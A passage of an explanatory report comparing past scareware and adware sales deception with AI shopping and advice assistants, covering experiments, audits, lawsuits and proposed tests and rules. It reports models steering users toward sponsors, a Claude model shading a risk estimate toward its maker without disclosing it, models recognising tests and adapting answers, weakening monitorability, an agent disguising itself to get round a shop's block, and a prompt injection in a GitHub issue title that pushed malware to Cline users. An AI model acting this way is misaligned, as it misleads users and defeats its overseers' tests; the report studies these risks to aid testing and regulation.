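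A model may also favour the person it works for. In *Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026), eight models advised a fictional company on whether to cut spending. Cuts would help the chief executive earn a $250,000 bonus. Putting the bonus at risk increased the recommended cuts by 8.1% of the budget among models that reported to the chief executive, and by 4.3% among models that reported to an outside auditor. The difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but a comparison with the auditor and the board combined met it. Several of the models were small or old, so this is only modest evidence about current assistants.

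### Newer models

Developers have replaced many of the models in Wu's experiments, and there is much less evidence about their successors. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested GPT-6 Sol in a small simulated shop. The model asked a customer one question, and a recommender that didn't know about any sponsor then used the answer to choose between two products. Telling GPT-6 Sol that the platform would benefit from selling one of the products changed none of the 40 choices.

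An explicit instruction to ask a slanted question did raise the share of sponsored choices, from 40% to 70%. For example, if two pairs of headphones have equal battery life and the sponsor's pair is more comfortable, the model might ask whether comfort or battery life matters more. The customer answers honestly but never gets to mention the feature on which the rival pair is better. PC Health Check likewise based its diagnosis on truthful answers to a few chosen questions.

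The result for the mild instruction is encouraging, but the test covered only 20 distinct situations and only the choice of question, so it can't show that GPT-6 Sol would resist the flight website's prompt. *Whom Do AI Agents Serve?* (Wadi and Ma, 2026), which Li also cites, varied whom a shopping agent worked for and linked sponsorship bias to that role.

Sponsors can influence an assistant's choices even when they don't pay its operator. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents buying products from simulated online shops that favoured certain items. With low reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol bought the best product for the user every time in a neutral shop, but only 63.3% of the time when the shop gave sponsored products better positions, and 51.7% when it used eight sales techniques at once, including fake urgency and delayed charges. More reasoning raised that last figure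 to 90%. Older models did much worse.

In a larger shop, with 2,112 products spread over 88 pages, GPT-5.6 Sol with high reasoning effort found the best product in 90% of neutral trials but in none of the 50 trials where the shop used its sales techniques. In each of those 50 trials, the model bought an acceptable product from the first page. A subscription may therefore protect users from the assistant's maker but not from the sales techniques of the shops it visits.

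### Exaggerating a risk to sell the remedy

None of these experiments tests for the central deception of scareware, which was inventing or exaggerating a problem to sell the fix. The traveller already needed a flight, and the person who asked about debt was already short of money. A closer test would give the model a healthy computer to examine and a repair service to sell, then count how often it invented or exaggerated a fault. There appears to be no published experiment of this kind, for computers or any other product.

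Fake virus warnings used fear to sell software, and some studies cover parts of this tactic. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) lists appeals to fear and false urgency, both common in those warnings, as manipulative techniques. But a model can frighten someone without having anything to sell. In the e-book experiment, models sometimes added caveats and warnings to books that competed with sponsored ones. This is closer to a sales tactic, although choosing a poor novel does little harm.

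Training could make invented claims more likely. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) examined models trained to win customers with sales pitches. In one example, the original model made no claim about what a product was made of. After one kind of training it mentioned "high-quality materials", and after another it said the product was silicone, though the product description didn't mention silicone. The flight assistants made no such false claims, but Wu and colleagues had only prompted them. An operator that trained a model on its sales figures might get a less truthful assistant without asking for one.

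Scareware exaggerates risks, but the clearest evidence that a commercial interest can alter a model's estimate of a risk shows a model lowering its estimate. Betley and colleagues had a user ask how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst and mention a possible investment in an AI company. Claude Opus 4.8 gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI, and mostly failed to disclose that the choice of company had affected its answer. GPT models showed no such bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was slightly biased against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude models, which may make Claude look worse than its competitors, and they describe many of the biases they found as small.

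## Do AI products on sale already show the old practices?

Experiments show that many models will promote a sponsor when their instructions suggest it, but they don't show how often companies give such instructions. Evidence about real products comes from a census, a few audits, some legal disputes and one attack. It mostly covers practices that leave traces outsiders can find, such as a link or an email.

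### Adverts inside the tools that agents use

Suppose a user asks an agent to find headphones. The agent calls a shopping tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and the tool's server returns a text list of products, perhaps with "sponsored" beside one of them. The model then writes an answer in its own words. The user doesn't normally see the list, so the advert reaches them only if the model mentions the product, and the label only if the model repeats it. On a web page, the browser shows the advert and its label together, and American and European disclosure rules assume that people see both.

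*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) measured how common these adverts are. In November 2026 the researchers collected the addresses of public MCP servers from places where setting one up leaves a trace, including package registries where programmers publish code, public logs of website certificates, 41 directories of MCP tools, and configuration files on GitHub. They also identified 173 advertising networks that target AI agents and followed their links to servers. Of the 332,130 addresses they contacted, 101,363 responded without requiring a login and listed their tools.

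The researchers then sent test queries to tools that appeared only to look things up, to avoid buying or changing anything. They got usable results from 79,892 servers. Automated searches flagged possible adverts, such as links with affiliate codes, and language models checked a large sample of the flagged servers. The researchers also examined the code of 122,656 packages that users can run on their own computers.

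Only 579 of the open addresses (0.57%) showed evidence of advertising. Of these, 226 returned adverts during the tests, while the others only mentioned sponsored or affiliate content in their descriptions. Among the packages, 52 (0.04%) contained adverts.

The people who ran the servers were the most likely source of the adverts on about half of the 226 servers and in nearly all of the 52 packages. Only ten servers mentioned one of the 173 networks in their descriptions. But the researchers couldn't tell who had inserted 41.7% of the adverts, so these figures may understate the networks' role.

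Most of the adverts the researchers could trace to a server's owner were affiliate links, which earn the owner a commission if someone buys. If the owner adds such a link to a product the tool would have listed anyway, the user may lose nothing. Sponsored items, which can change what the agent sees and in what order, appeared on only nine servers.

American and European rules and guidance call for several kinds of disclosure. The table shows how often the 6,499 adverts in the test results included each one.

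| Information given to the agent | Share of adverts |
|---|---|
| Name of the advertiser | 30.0% |
| The commercial relationship | 28.7% |
| An explicit sponsored label | 9.3% |
| Separation from unpaid results | 6.5% |
| Why the server chose this advert | 5.5% |
| None of these | 42.2% |

Servers adapted their adverts to the user, but the amount each tool disclosed in its labels did not change. Repeating a query returned almost the same adverts, while adding an intention to buy, as in "buy headphones online", changed many of them. A tool's owner may have a reason to disclose little, because experiments cited by Pouryousef and colleagues found that agents are less likely to choose a product labelled "sponsored".

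In 64.9% of cases, the agent also couldn't tell from the link where it led. Most of these links went first to the server owner's website, which then redirected the visitor. Such redirects also get past ordinary ad blockers. EasyList, a widely used list of advertising addresses, matched only 4.5% of the links, since blocking the rest would often mean blocking the tool's own website or the shop.

These adverts resemble the old affiliate schemes, in which distributors earned commissions and users couldn't see who was paying. But the census counted adverts and didn't check whether the tools made false claims. A shopping tool that earns an undisclosed commission on good headphones is different from a program that sells a cure for a virus that doesn't exist.

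The true number of servers with adverts is probably higher, because another 159,724 addresses required a login and the two largest directories blocked the researchers' crawler. The census also counted every server equally, although one popular shopping tool might reach more people than hundreds of obscure ones.

### ChatGPT's adverts stay outside the answer

AI companies also sell adverts in their own products. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* (2026) lists Perplexity, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's AI Mode and Amazon's Rufus as assistants that had shown or tested adverts by January 2026. It also describes widespread speculation among ChatGPT users that the answers they saw included paid placements. OpenAI hadn't yet begun testing adverts, so users' impressions aren't a reliable way to detect paid advice.

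Since the test began, ChatGPT has chosen adverts separately from writing its answer. According to *CHO-Bench* (2026), an advertiser supplies a card that users see and "context hints" that help the system match the advert to conversations. The system ranks the candidate adverts, runs an auction based partly on relevance, and shows the chosen card below the answer.

Outside checks support OpenAI's promise to keep adverts separate from answers. For *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (2026), Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa used 91 simulated accounts to hold more than 127,000 conversations. According to Communicate's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, they collected 3,602 adverts from 191 advertisers, all clearly separated from the text of the answers. Search Engine Land reported that every advert in a different dataset appeared below the answer.

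That second dataset comes from SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software. Its *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* found that in 96.37% of placements, the answer didn't cite the advertiser. This makes it unlikely that buying an advert routinely leads to a citation. But an answer can favour a product without citing its maker, so a better test would compare answers about the same products before and after their makers began advertising.

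So far, ChatGPT's adverts differ from the old practice of disguising a sales pitch as a diagnosis. They also don't yet support the prediction that payments will affect a large assistant's answers.

OpenAI has been less consistent about where adverts may appear. In January it planned to keep them away from sensitive topics such as health and politics. By August it allowed some health and finance adverts and had changed its advertising rules four times since March, according to *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026). SE Ranking found adverts on 28.69% of its healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. Some of those prompts may have been harmless questions about products such as toothbrushes, so the figure doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. But OpenAI writes these rules itself and can change them quickly.

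The audit by Lurie and colleagues also found that accounts simulating people in poorer neighbourhoods saw more adverts. Each additional $1,000 of median household income reduced the odds of seeing one by about 2%. If that rate holds across incomes, a median income $50,000 higher would cut the odds to just over a third. The audit can't show whether anyone deliberately targeted poorer users. The simulated accounts may simply have had different kinds of conversations.

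Assistants can also earn money from users' attention without showing adverts. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Perplexity share consumer data with companies such as Meta, Google and TikTok for advertising and analytics. This resembles Avast's business because in both cases the data comes from a product people use for something else. The two would match only if the assistants' makers also misled users about what they shared.

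### Assistants that have a favourite

Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues also examined the recommendations themselves. They took 117 requests for product advice from published chat logs and, without logging in, submitted each one three times to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google Search. Some Google searches also returned an AI Overview, which is a generated summary. The first three rows of the table cover answers that named at least one product or brand.

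| | ChatGPT | Gemini | AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated a preference in the first person | 79% | 7% | 2% |
| Called a product the best | 73% | 43% | 48% |
| Asked the user a question | 82% | 94% | 97% |
| Average overlap between products in repeated answers | 18% | 29% | 42% |

ChatGPT was the most likely to present a product as its own choice and the least likely to name the same products again. The researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products, so the true overlap was higher. Even so, two people who ask ChatGPT the same question may each get a confident personal recommendation for a different phone.

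The audit didn't test for paid influence, and an unstable answer is almost the opposite of PC Health Check's fixed diagnosis. But the instability would help a dishonest provider. If recommendations already change from one request to the next, a customer has no reason to suspect one that favours an advertiser.

The researchers sent the same requests through the APIs, the interfaces that software developers use to reach a company's models. On average, ChatGPT and its API shared 12.0% of their cited websites, and Gemini and its API shared 14.8%. Each product and its API may not have used identical models, so the researchers couldn't attribute the difference to the API alone. Still, a laboratory test that uses an API may poorly reflect what customers see.

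### A cheaper plan behind the cancel button

Microsoft's legal trouble over Copilot is about how the company sold the assistant, not what the assistant recommended. Microsoft added Copilot to the personal and family versions of Microsoft 365, its subscription to Word, Excel and other programs, and raised the price. In Australia, a personal plan went from A$109 to A$159 a year and a family plan from A$139 to A$179.

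In October 2025 the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued Microsoft, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million customers. According to the ACCC's *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, two emails and a blog post gave subscribers the impression that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Subscribers could also switch to "Classic" plans, which kept the old features at the old price, but they could find these plans only by clicking "Cancel subscription" and continuing to the next page. The ACCC alleges that Microsoft hid the plans deliberately.

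TweakTown's *Australian government sues Microsoft for 'deliberately' hiding Copilot-free Microsoft 365 plans* quotes Microsoft's first response, that "consumer trust and transparency are top priorities". In November 2025 Microsoft apologised to Australian subscribers and offered refunds to those who switched to a Classic plan. The refunds would not meet all of the ACCC's demands, because it had also asked the court for penalties.

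The dispute has since spread to Britain, where the Competition and Markets Authority opened its own investigation on July 29, 2026. It will examine whether Microsoft's marketing led some customers to pay more than necessary (The News International, *UK regulator probes Microsoft over copilot pricing*, 2026). As in Australia, the issue is a cheaper Classic plan that customers may not have known about (Stanciuc, *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises*, 2026).

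If the ACCC is right, Microsoft used one of the four old sales techniques almost exactly by presenting a more expensive product as the only way forward. But Microsoft didn't invent a problem, and subscribers could judge the product better than someone paying for virus removal can. They knew whether they wanted Copilot, but not that they could refuse it and keep everything else.

Customers helped expose the practice, as outsiders had in the Sony BMG and Lenovo cases. The ACCC credits consumer reports and online forums such as Reddit, and says the consumer reports were especially helpful in identifying the Classic plans. It sued within a year of Microsoft's first announcement, sooner than regulators acted in most of the older cases, although filing a lawsuit is much easier than winning or settling one.

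The possible penalty is also larger than in the FTC's settlements, which mostly took back only the gains. For each breach, an Australian court can impose up to the greatest of A$50 million, three times the benefit gained or, if it can't determine the benefit, 30% of turnover during the period. Ignoring delay, a penalty of three times the profit removes the incentive to mislead customers if the company has at least a one-in-three chance of having to pay it.

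### An agent that looked like a person

Deceptive sellers disguised their websites and installers to avoid being blocked, and in November 2025 Amazon accused Perplexity of a similar disguise. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. In a federal lawsuit in California, Amazon alleges that the agent presented itself as an ordinary Chrome browser used by a person. Amazon also alleges that when it blocked the agent in August 2025, Perplexity released an update within a day to get around the block.

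Amazon argued that a business should be able to decide whether to admit automated shoppers, and that it can't do so if they hide what they are. It also said the agent put customers' data at risk and gave them a worse shopping experience. Perplexity replied that the agent works for the customer and should have the same permissions. In its view, Amazon objected because software doesn't look at adverts or respond to offers of extra products.

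In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney issued a preliminary order barring Perplexity's Comet agent from customers' password-protected Amazon accounts during the lawsuit. She found strong evidence that Comet had entered the accounts with the customers' permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit temporarily suspended her order later that month. Neither decision settled whether Perplexity had broken the law.

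Even if Amazon's account is correct, this case differs importantly from the old practice. Malware sellers and bundlers hid from security companies trying to protect the user, whereas Comet was shopping at its users' request and allegedly deceived a shop that sells adverts and competing products. Disguise might even help the user, because a shop that recognizes an agent can target it with sales techniques like those in the CAVEAT study.

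There is still a good argument for making agents identify themselves. A shop that can't tell an agent from a customer will find it harder to notice a hijacked agent or work out who placed a mistaken order. An agent that can disguise itself from Amazon could also disguise itself from a researcher testing whether it treats customers fairly.

### OpenClaw arrives uninvited

In early 2026, thousands of computers received the OpenClaw agent through Cline, an AI assistant for programmers, although their owners hadn't asked for it. Krebs on Security describes how this happened, drawing on an analysis by the security firm grith.ai.

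Cline's developers used an AI model to sort problem reports on GitHub. Anyone could submit a report, and the system didn't properly check titles for instructions to the model. On January 28 an attacker submitted a report whose title appeared to be about performance but told the model to install a package from a particular address. The attacker then used several other security weaknesses to get a malicious package into Cline's nightly release process. Cline's users received it as an official update, which installed OpenClaw with full access to their systems.

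For the user, this closely resembles the worst installations of the 2000s, when some of Zango's distributors used browser security holes to install adware without asking. Grith points out that the programmers had authorized Cline to act for them but had never evaluated, configured or agreed to OpenClaw.

Pay-per-install networks, however, had customers who paid for each new computer. Nothing in Krebs's account suggests that anyone paid for these installations or that OpenClaw's developers were involved. Cline was a victim of the attack, as were its users. The incident shows that someone can distribute an agent without users' consent, but it does not yet show that anyone does so as a business.

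Such a trade could also work by persuading agents. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) planted fake web pages that recommended invented add-ons for agents. Two GPT models accepted the add-ons in 17 of 18 laboratory cases.

### How much do low numbers prove?

Few MCP tools carry adverts, which is evidence against the most pessimistic reading of the old cases, that opportunity and payment are enough to corrupt a market quickly. Only one open server in 175 shows signs of advertising, and hardly any mention one of the 173 networks ready to sell adverts for agents. ChatGPT has shown adverts since February, but no audit has found them inside its answers. None of the products described here invented a fault to sell the repair.

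This evidence is weaker because the market is young. By the time Kotzias and colleagues found potentially unwanted programs on more than half of the computers they studied, adware makers had been paying distributors for about a decade. The figures also measure different things, since one is for computers and the other is for servers. The owner of a server with no users has little to gain from adverts and may add them only after the server becomes popular.

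Deception can also stay hidden for years, as it did at Avast and Office Depot. ChatGPT has carried adverts for only ten months. If a provider had begun quietly favouring its advertisers this spring, it might not have been discovered yet. The audits so far are best at finding adverts that are easy to recognise.

Pouryousef and colleagues expect adverts for agents to become more common, and describe their census as a record of an early market. They may be right, but some of the 173 networks have already closed, and unwanted software became much rarer after browsers and antivirus companies began to block it. Repeating the census would show whether the market is growing or shrinking, especially if it weighted each tool by its number of users.

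## Which of the old tests and rules would work on AI assistants?

FTC investigators and television reporters caught deceptive sellers by giving them healthy computers. The same test would work on AI assistants, but it would take many more trials. The old rules are harder to reuse because they were written for software that showed every customer the same messages.

### Giving an agent a healthy computer

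A tester would prepare a computer and have an independent technician confirm that nothing is wrong with it. The tester would then open a fresh session with an AI assistant, ask whether the computer needs anything, and record whether the assistant names a fault or urges a purchase. The assistant's operator would earn money from a purchase only in a randomly chosen half of the sessions, with everything else kept the same.

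Reporting a fault that doesn't exist is wrong in either group, but comparing the groups shows whether a commission makes it more common. If the agent does this in 5% of sessions whether or not its operator earns a commission, the product is unreliable, but the commission isn't the cause.

A researcher who writes the system prompt can create both groups in a laboratory, as Wu and colleagues did with flights. Someone testing a finished product can't stop the payments its operator receives. They could repeat the test before and after a company starts paying the operator, but other things may change between the two tests. The operator could easily run a proper experiment by hiding all information about payments from the assistant in a random 1% of conversations, and a regulator could ask for the results.

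The test can use an account instead of a computer. A tester might give a shopping agent an account with a subscription that already covers everything the customer uses, or give a financial assistant the records of a household with enough insurance. In both cases the right advice is to buy nothing, though experts will agree less readily on whether a household has enough insurance than on whether a computer has malware.

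Testers need a computer with a problem that its owner can fix for free, such as a full disk, as well as a healthy one, because a healthy computer can't show whether an assistant keeps quiet about free repairs. They should count how often the assistant offers only a paid solution. They should also include questions that assume the wrong cause. German repair shops charged much more when a customer wrongly blamed the main board, and a model might likewise agree with a user who wrongly assumes there is a virus and asks which program will remove it.

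### How many sessions it takes

Because an agent's answers vary, a handful of computers like KIRO's isn't enough, and a tester has to compare rates. Suppose an agent wrongly urges a purchase in 2% of sessions when its operator earns nothing and in 7% when it earns a commission. Both rates are invented. The number of sessions needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

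The two rates are p₁ and p₂. The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 7% and 2%, n is 7.84 × 0.0847 / 0.0025, or about 266. The tester would expect the agent to urge a purchase about 19 times in one group and five times in the other.

Smaller differences take far more sessions to detect. Detecting a rise from 2% to 4% requires about 1,140 sessions per group, and detecting a rise from 2% to 3% requires about 3,800. Such differences still matter for a popular product. If ten million people a month asked an assistant to check their computers, a rise of one percentage point would mean it urged 100,000 more of them each month to buy something they didn't need.

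Agents work quickly, so running a few thousand sessions is practical. But 266 sessions with one question on one computer show only how the agent responds to that question on that computer. Testers should use many computers and questions, and use each in both groups so that differences between computers cancel out.

The product may also change during the test, because an operator can rewrite the system prompt or switch to another model without telling anyone. If testers ran one group in March and the other in May, they might be comparing two models. They can avoid this by alternating between the groups, but a good result still applies only to the version they tested. Office Depot used the same program for years, so a single test was a much better guide to what later customers would see.

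### When the model recognizes the test

Some old bundled installers checked whether they were running on a virtual machine and withheld their offers if they were. A language model may recognize a test without being programmed to look for one. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports that OpenAI says its newer models can often do this. A model that notices a test may give the answers its evaluators expect instead of behaving as it would in daily use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

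It may also be getting harder to catch misbehaviour outside tests. Developers often use one model to monitor another by reading its actions and the reasoning text in which it plans them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the AI Security Institute, a British government research body, reports that several of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying paper, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than they had expected.

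These documents are about safety, and a model that recognizes a test of dangerous behaviour may not recognize a question about a slow laptop as a test. But an unused computer, like those in KIRO's test, can reveal the test. An agent that finds no documents, browsing history or installed programs has good evidence that nobody uses the machine. AIAIAI.FYI advises software developers to put realistic data in their test environments, since inconsistencies can reveal the test. A used laptop that a technician has checked would be better for this test than a new one.

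If models behave better when they recognize a test, a tester who finds bias can still trust the finding, because the real rate is probably at least as high. A finding of no bias is less reliable. Suppose an agent on commission urges needless purchases on 7% of real customers but does so in only 2% of the tests it recognizes, and it recognizes half of them. The tester would then measure about 4.5%, and would need about 785 sessions per group to distinguish that from 2%, compared with 266 to distinguish 7% from 2%.

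Researchers could avoid the problem by studying real conversations that customers have agreed to share. But no technician would have checked those customers' computers beforehand, so the researchers often couldn't tell whether the agent's diagnosis was wrong.

### How much can outsiders verify?

Someone inside the company could read the system prompts and the contracts with advertisers. Outsiders have recently gained more of this kind of access, though for a different purpose. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reviews Anthropic's reports on the risk of catastrophic harm from its models.

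Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) begin *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by stating the severe limits of METR's October review. They worked solely from Anthropic's internal report, so they could judge its reasoning but not check the evidence behind it. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after hearing the company's comments.

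The terms have since improved. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that from October 15, six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact confidential information, but METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

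Neither review covered sales. If a reviewer had the level of access granted in November, but to an assistant's advertising business, they could probably find a deliberate bias much sooner than the FTC found out about Office Depot. An accidental bias leaves no incriminating message, so the reviewer would also have to run tests.

Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of auditing AI companies is premature. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and it is hard to tell whether training has just taught models to game the benchmarks. Sales bias is easier to measure, because a technician can establish that a laptop has no virus. But a company could still train its model to pass published tests on healthy computers, so testers would have to keep some computers and questions secret and replace them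 regularly.

Companies also choose whether to admit reviewers. A large provider may accept them to protect its reputation, but an anonymous developer of an OpenClaw add-on won't, and invented faults are more likely to come from developers like that.

### Microsoft's criteria in a conversation

Microsoft's 2018 criteria for coercive messages cover wording, so in principle they would work on an AI assistant as well as on a registry cleaner. The table applies Microsoft's three signs of coercion to invented answers from an assistant to the owner of a laptop with a full disk.

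| Sign of coercion | Answer that shows it | Answer that avoids it but can still mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerates a fault and demands payment or another action | "Your disk is failing. Buy storage now or lose your files." | "Your disk is nearly full. Our storage plan would give you more room." |
| Suggests that nothing else will help | "Only a storage plan can fix this." | "Most people in your position choose a storage plan." |
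| Sets a deadline | "You have until midnight to fix this." | "I can set that up for you now." |

The criteria would catch the crude answers in the middle column. The answers in the right column may all be true, and they mislead only because they omit the free tools in Windows. A rule for assistants would need a fourth sign: recommending a paid solution without mentioning a free one that the assistant knows about and that would work as well.

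Microsoft's 2016 rule that cleaner programs must give details of what they find would also need to change for AI assistants, because a language model can invent the details. The rule should require evidence from outside the conversation, such as a link to the Windows page that shows what is filling the disk.

Enforcement would be the main difficulty. Antivirus software can recognize a cleaner's file and delete it, but an assistant generates its messages on a remote server and words them differently each time. Someone would have to review large numbers of private conversations, probably using another model as the judge. Three such models gave widely different verdicts on the same thousand flight recommendations. Even with a reliable judge, it isn't clear what Microsoft should do about an assistant that coerces one user in 50. Removing it would deprive the other 49 of a useful product, and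 if the assistant competed with Copilot, Microsoft would be punishing a rival.

Applying the criteria to the system prompt would be simpler. An instruction to frighten customers or invent deadlines is fixed text, like the messages in an old utility, and a regulator could demand to see it. But checking the prompt would miss any bias that came from training.

### A label that the model can't leave out

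When a shopping tool returns a sponsored product, the model decides whether to tell the user about the sponsorship. Pouryousef and colleagues propose to take that decision away from the model. Under their proposal, the tool's server would attach a separate set of labelled fields to each advert in its MCP results:

- a flag that marks the item as sponsored
- the advertiser
- the reason the server selected this advert
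- the commercial relationship, such as a commission
- the destination of the link

The client, the program where the user reads the answer, would then display these fields beside the product. If a user asked for headphones and the model called a sponsored pair the best, the label would appear next to that recommendation even if the model didn't mention the sponsor.

Pouryousef and colleagues want the annotation for adverts to be part of the MCP standard, because MCP is the only interface that all the servers share. Advertising networks couldn't introduce the annotation by themselves, because the people who run the servers insert many of the adverts. Some servers already put information about adverts in separate fields. Those adverts included an average of 3.00 of the five kinds of disclosure the researchers looked for, compared with 1.17 for adverts with labels written into the text. Part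 of this gap is automatic, because a separate field labels the advert and sets it apart from unpaid results.

Servers would label their own adverts, so a dishonest owner could leave the flag out. Clients and directories could check for this by looking for affiliate codes in unflagged links. Of the adverts in the census, 41.7% had such a code. They could also look for links that pass through the server owner's own website, although some of these may have nothing to do with payment.

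The annotation would also miss commercial influence that doesn't come through a tool. If an operator's system prompt tells the model to recommend a sponsor, or the model learned in training to prefer its maker's products, no server has an advert to declare. The e-book experiment showed that even an honest label may not help much when a chatbot is trying to persuade. And if the agent buys the headphones without showing the user a list, the user won't see the label.

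### Permissions, second opinions and card disputes

Limited permissions protect people even from an assistant that intends harm. An agent can diagnose a slow laptop by reading its settings and measuring its disk, without permission to read email, delete files or spend money. If the owner grants those permissions separately and only when a repair requires them, the agent can't plant evidence of a fault or hide the bank's message about a payment.

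However, an assistant can give bad advice without any special access. Strict limits also make an agent less useful, so many people will remove them, as OpenClaw's users often do. The spending limit is the one most worth defending. Windows or the bank could show the seller and price of each purchase in its own window, which the agent can't alter.

Separating diagnosis from sale would remove the motive to invent a fault. A strict rule would bar an assistant's operator from earning money on any repair the assistant recommends. But such a rule could stop a built-in agent from offering its maker's own product, which is sometimes the best answer. Companies can also undo the separation by sharing the money, as Office Depot and Support.com did.

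Users can create some separation themselves by asking a second assistant that sells nothing. Suppose the first assistant reports a false fault to seven users in 100, and the second recognizes four in five of these false reports. If all seven users ask, only one or two are still deceived. The second assistant will help less if it makes the same mistakes as the first, which it may do if both use the same model. Users must also be suspicious enough to ask. The same is true of requesting a neutral table, which almost removed the bias toward sponsored flights.

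Card networks could watch for disputes about purchases that agents make. This would work well when an agent buys something its owner never approved, because the owner will see the charge. It would work as badly for needless repairs as it did for fake antivirus software, where few buyers disputed the charge. It would not catch advertising, because the advertiser pays the assistant's provider and the user has no charge to dispute.

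### Europe's proposal for shopping agents

On November 11, 2026, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Fairness Act*, which deals with agents directly. It would replace the EU's 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices with a regulation that applies in all 27 member states without separate national laws.

Article 26 covers businesses that offer consumers software that can conclude contracts on their behalf. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), written by lawyers at William Fry, explains that the software can be either a shop's own assistant or an independent agent that buys from many shops. When people first use an agent, they must choose whether to approve every purchase, approve only certain kinds, or let the agent buy without asking. They can change this setting at any time, and they keep their consumer rights even if they choose full autonomy.

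One clause overrides that choice if the agent's provider receives any payment for proposing a purchase or has a conflict of interest with the seller. The agent must then disclose this and wait for the customer's approval. Suppose a customer has told an agent to reorder printer ink whenever it runs low. The agent could buy the ink without asking if its provider earned only subscription fees, but if the provider earned a commission on the sale, the agent would have to disclose the commission and ask for approval each time.

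This makes agents that take commissions less convenient than their competitors, so providers would have a commercial reason to give commissions up. Most of the old rules, by contrast, only limited how a seller could act on a bad incentive. According to Dolejš's *Evropská komise předložila návrh Digital Fairness Act*, the law professor Christoph Busch, whose work the Commission drew on, considers the articles on agents the most innovative part of the proposal. The duty to disclose is supposed to stop agents from becoming "double agents".

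People may still approve these requests without reading them, as they once clicked "Express Install". An agent that asks about every purchase will train its users to say yes. The clause also leaves some of the likeliest abuses untouched:

- Article 26 is about software that concludes contracts. If a chatbot only recommends an optimizer and the user then buys it, the article probably doesn't apply.
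- The article excludes financial services, so it wouldn't apply to an agent that arranged payday loans like those in Wu's experiment.
- A model that favours certain products because of its training, with no payment or conflict of interest behind it, has nothing to disclose.

More general parts of the proposal could cover some of this. Article 10 would prohibit online interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers. According to Dolejš, the list of practices banned in all circumstances includes making the highlighted option seem like the customer's only choice, which is close to Microsoft's second sign of coercion. The ban would clearly apply to a payment page, but courts would have to decide whether it applies to a sentence in a chat.

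EU penalties could be much larger than those in the old American cases. *EU plans crackdown on unfair online practices* (Benton, 2026) reports that, alongside the crackdown, the Commission proposed a separate enforcement reform that would allow fines of up to 6% of a company's yearly worldwide turnover. For OpenAI, with revenue of about $50 billion a year, the maximum would be about $3 billion, roughly what ChatGPT's adverts would earn in a year at their highest reported rate.

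None of this is law yet. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, have yet to take positions, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026). The rules would apply 12 months after the regulation enters into force, so not before the end of 2027, and they may change a great deal before then. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

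In the joint DRCF statement *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), Britain's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators set out how existing rules apply to personal AI agents.

### What American law already allows

The FTC's general ban on deceptive practices applies whether the deception comes from a person, a program or a language model. The FTC doesn't have to prove that a company intended to deceive, so a company can't excuse a false diagnosis by saying that nobody told the model to make one. The FTC also requires companies to disclose adverts clearly and conspicuously. A "sponsored" label that is given to the model but not shown to the user would be hard to defend as conspicuous.

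The delays and small penalties of the older cases would remain a problem. The FTC would also need evidence of a pattern, such as results from a test with several hundred sessions, because one bad answer in a customer's screenshot could be an ordinary mistake.

Security companies can act faster than regulators if the law lets them block a deceptive agent. Section 230 protected Kaspersky when it blocked Zango's adware, and a deceptive add-on seems similar. No court appears to have decided whether this immunity covers blocking AI agents. The Enigma ruling would weaken the immunity for a company that blocks a competitor's product for anticompetitive reasons. That exception matters more for agents than it did for registry cleaners, because Microsoft sells its own agent along with Windows and its antivirus program. Without the exception, Microsoft could call a rival's agent objectionable and remove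 it, but the exception also lets the maker of a deceptive agent threaten to sue as an injured competitor.

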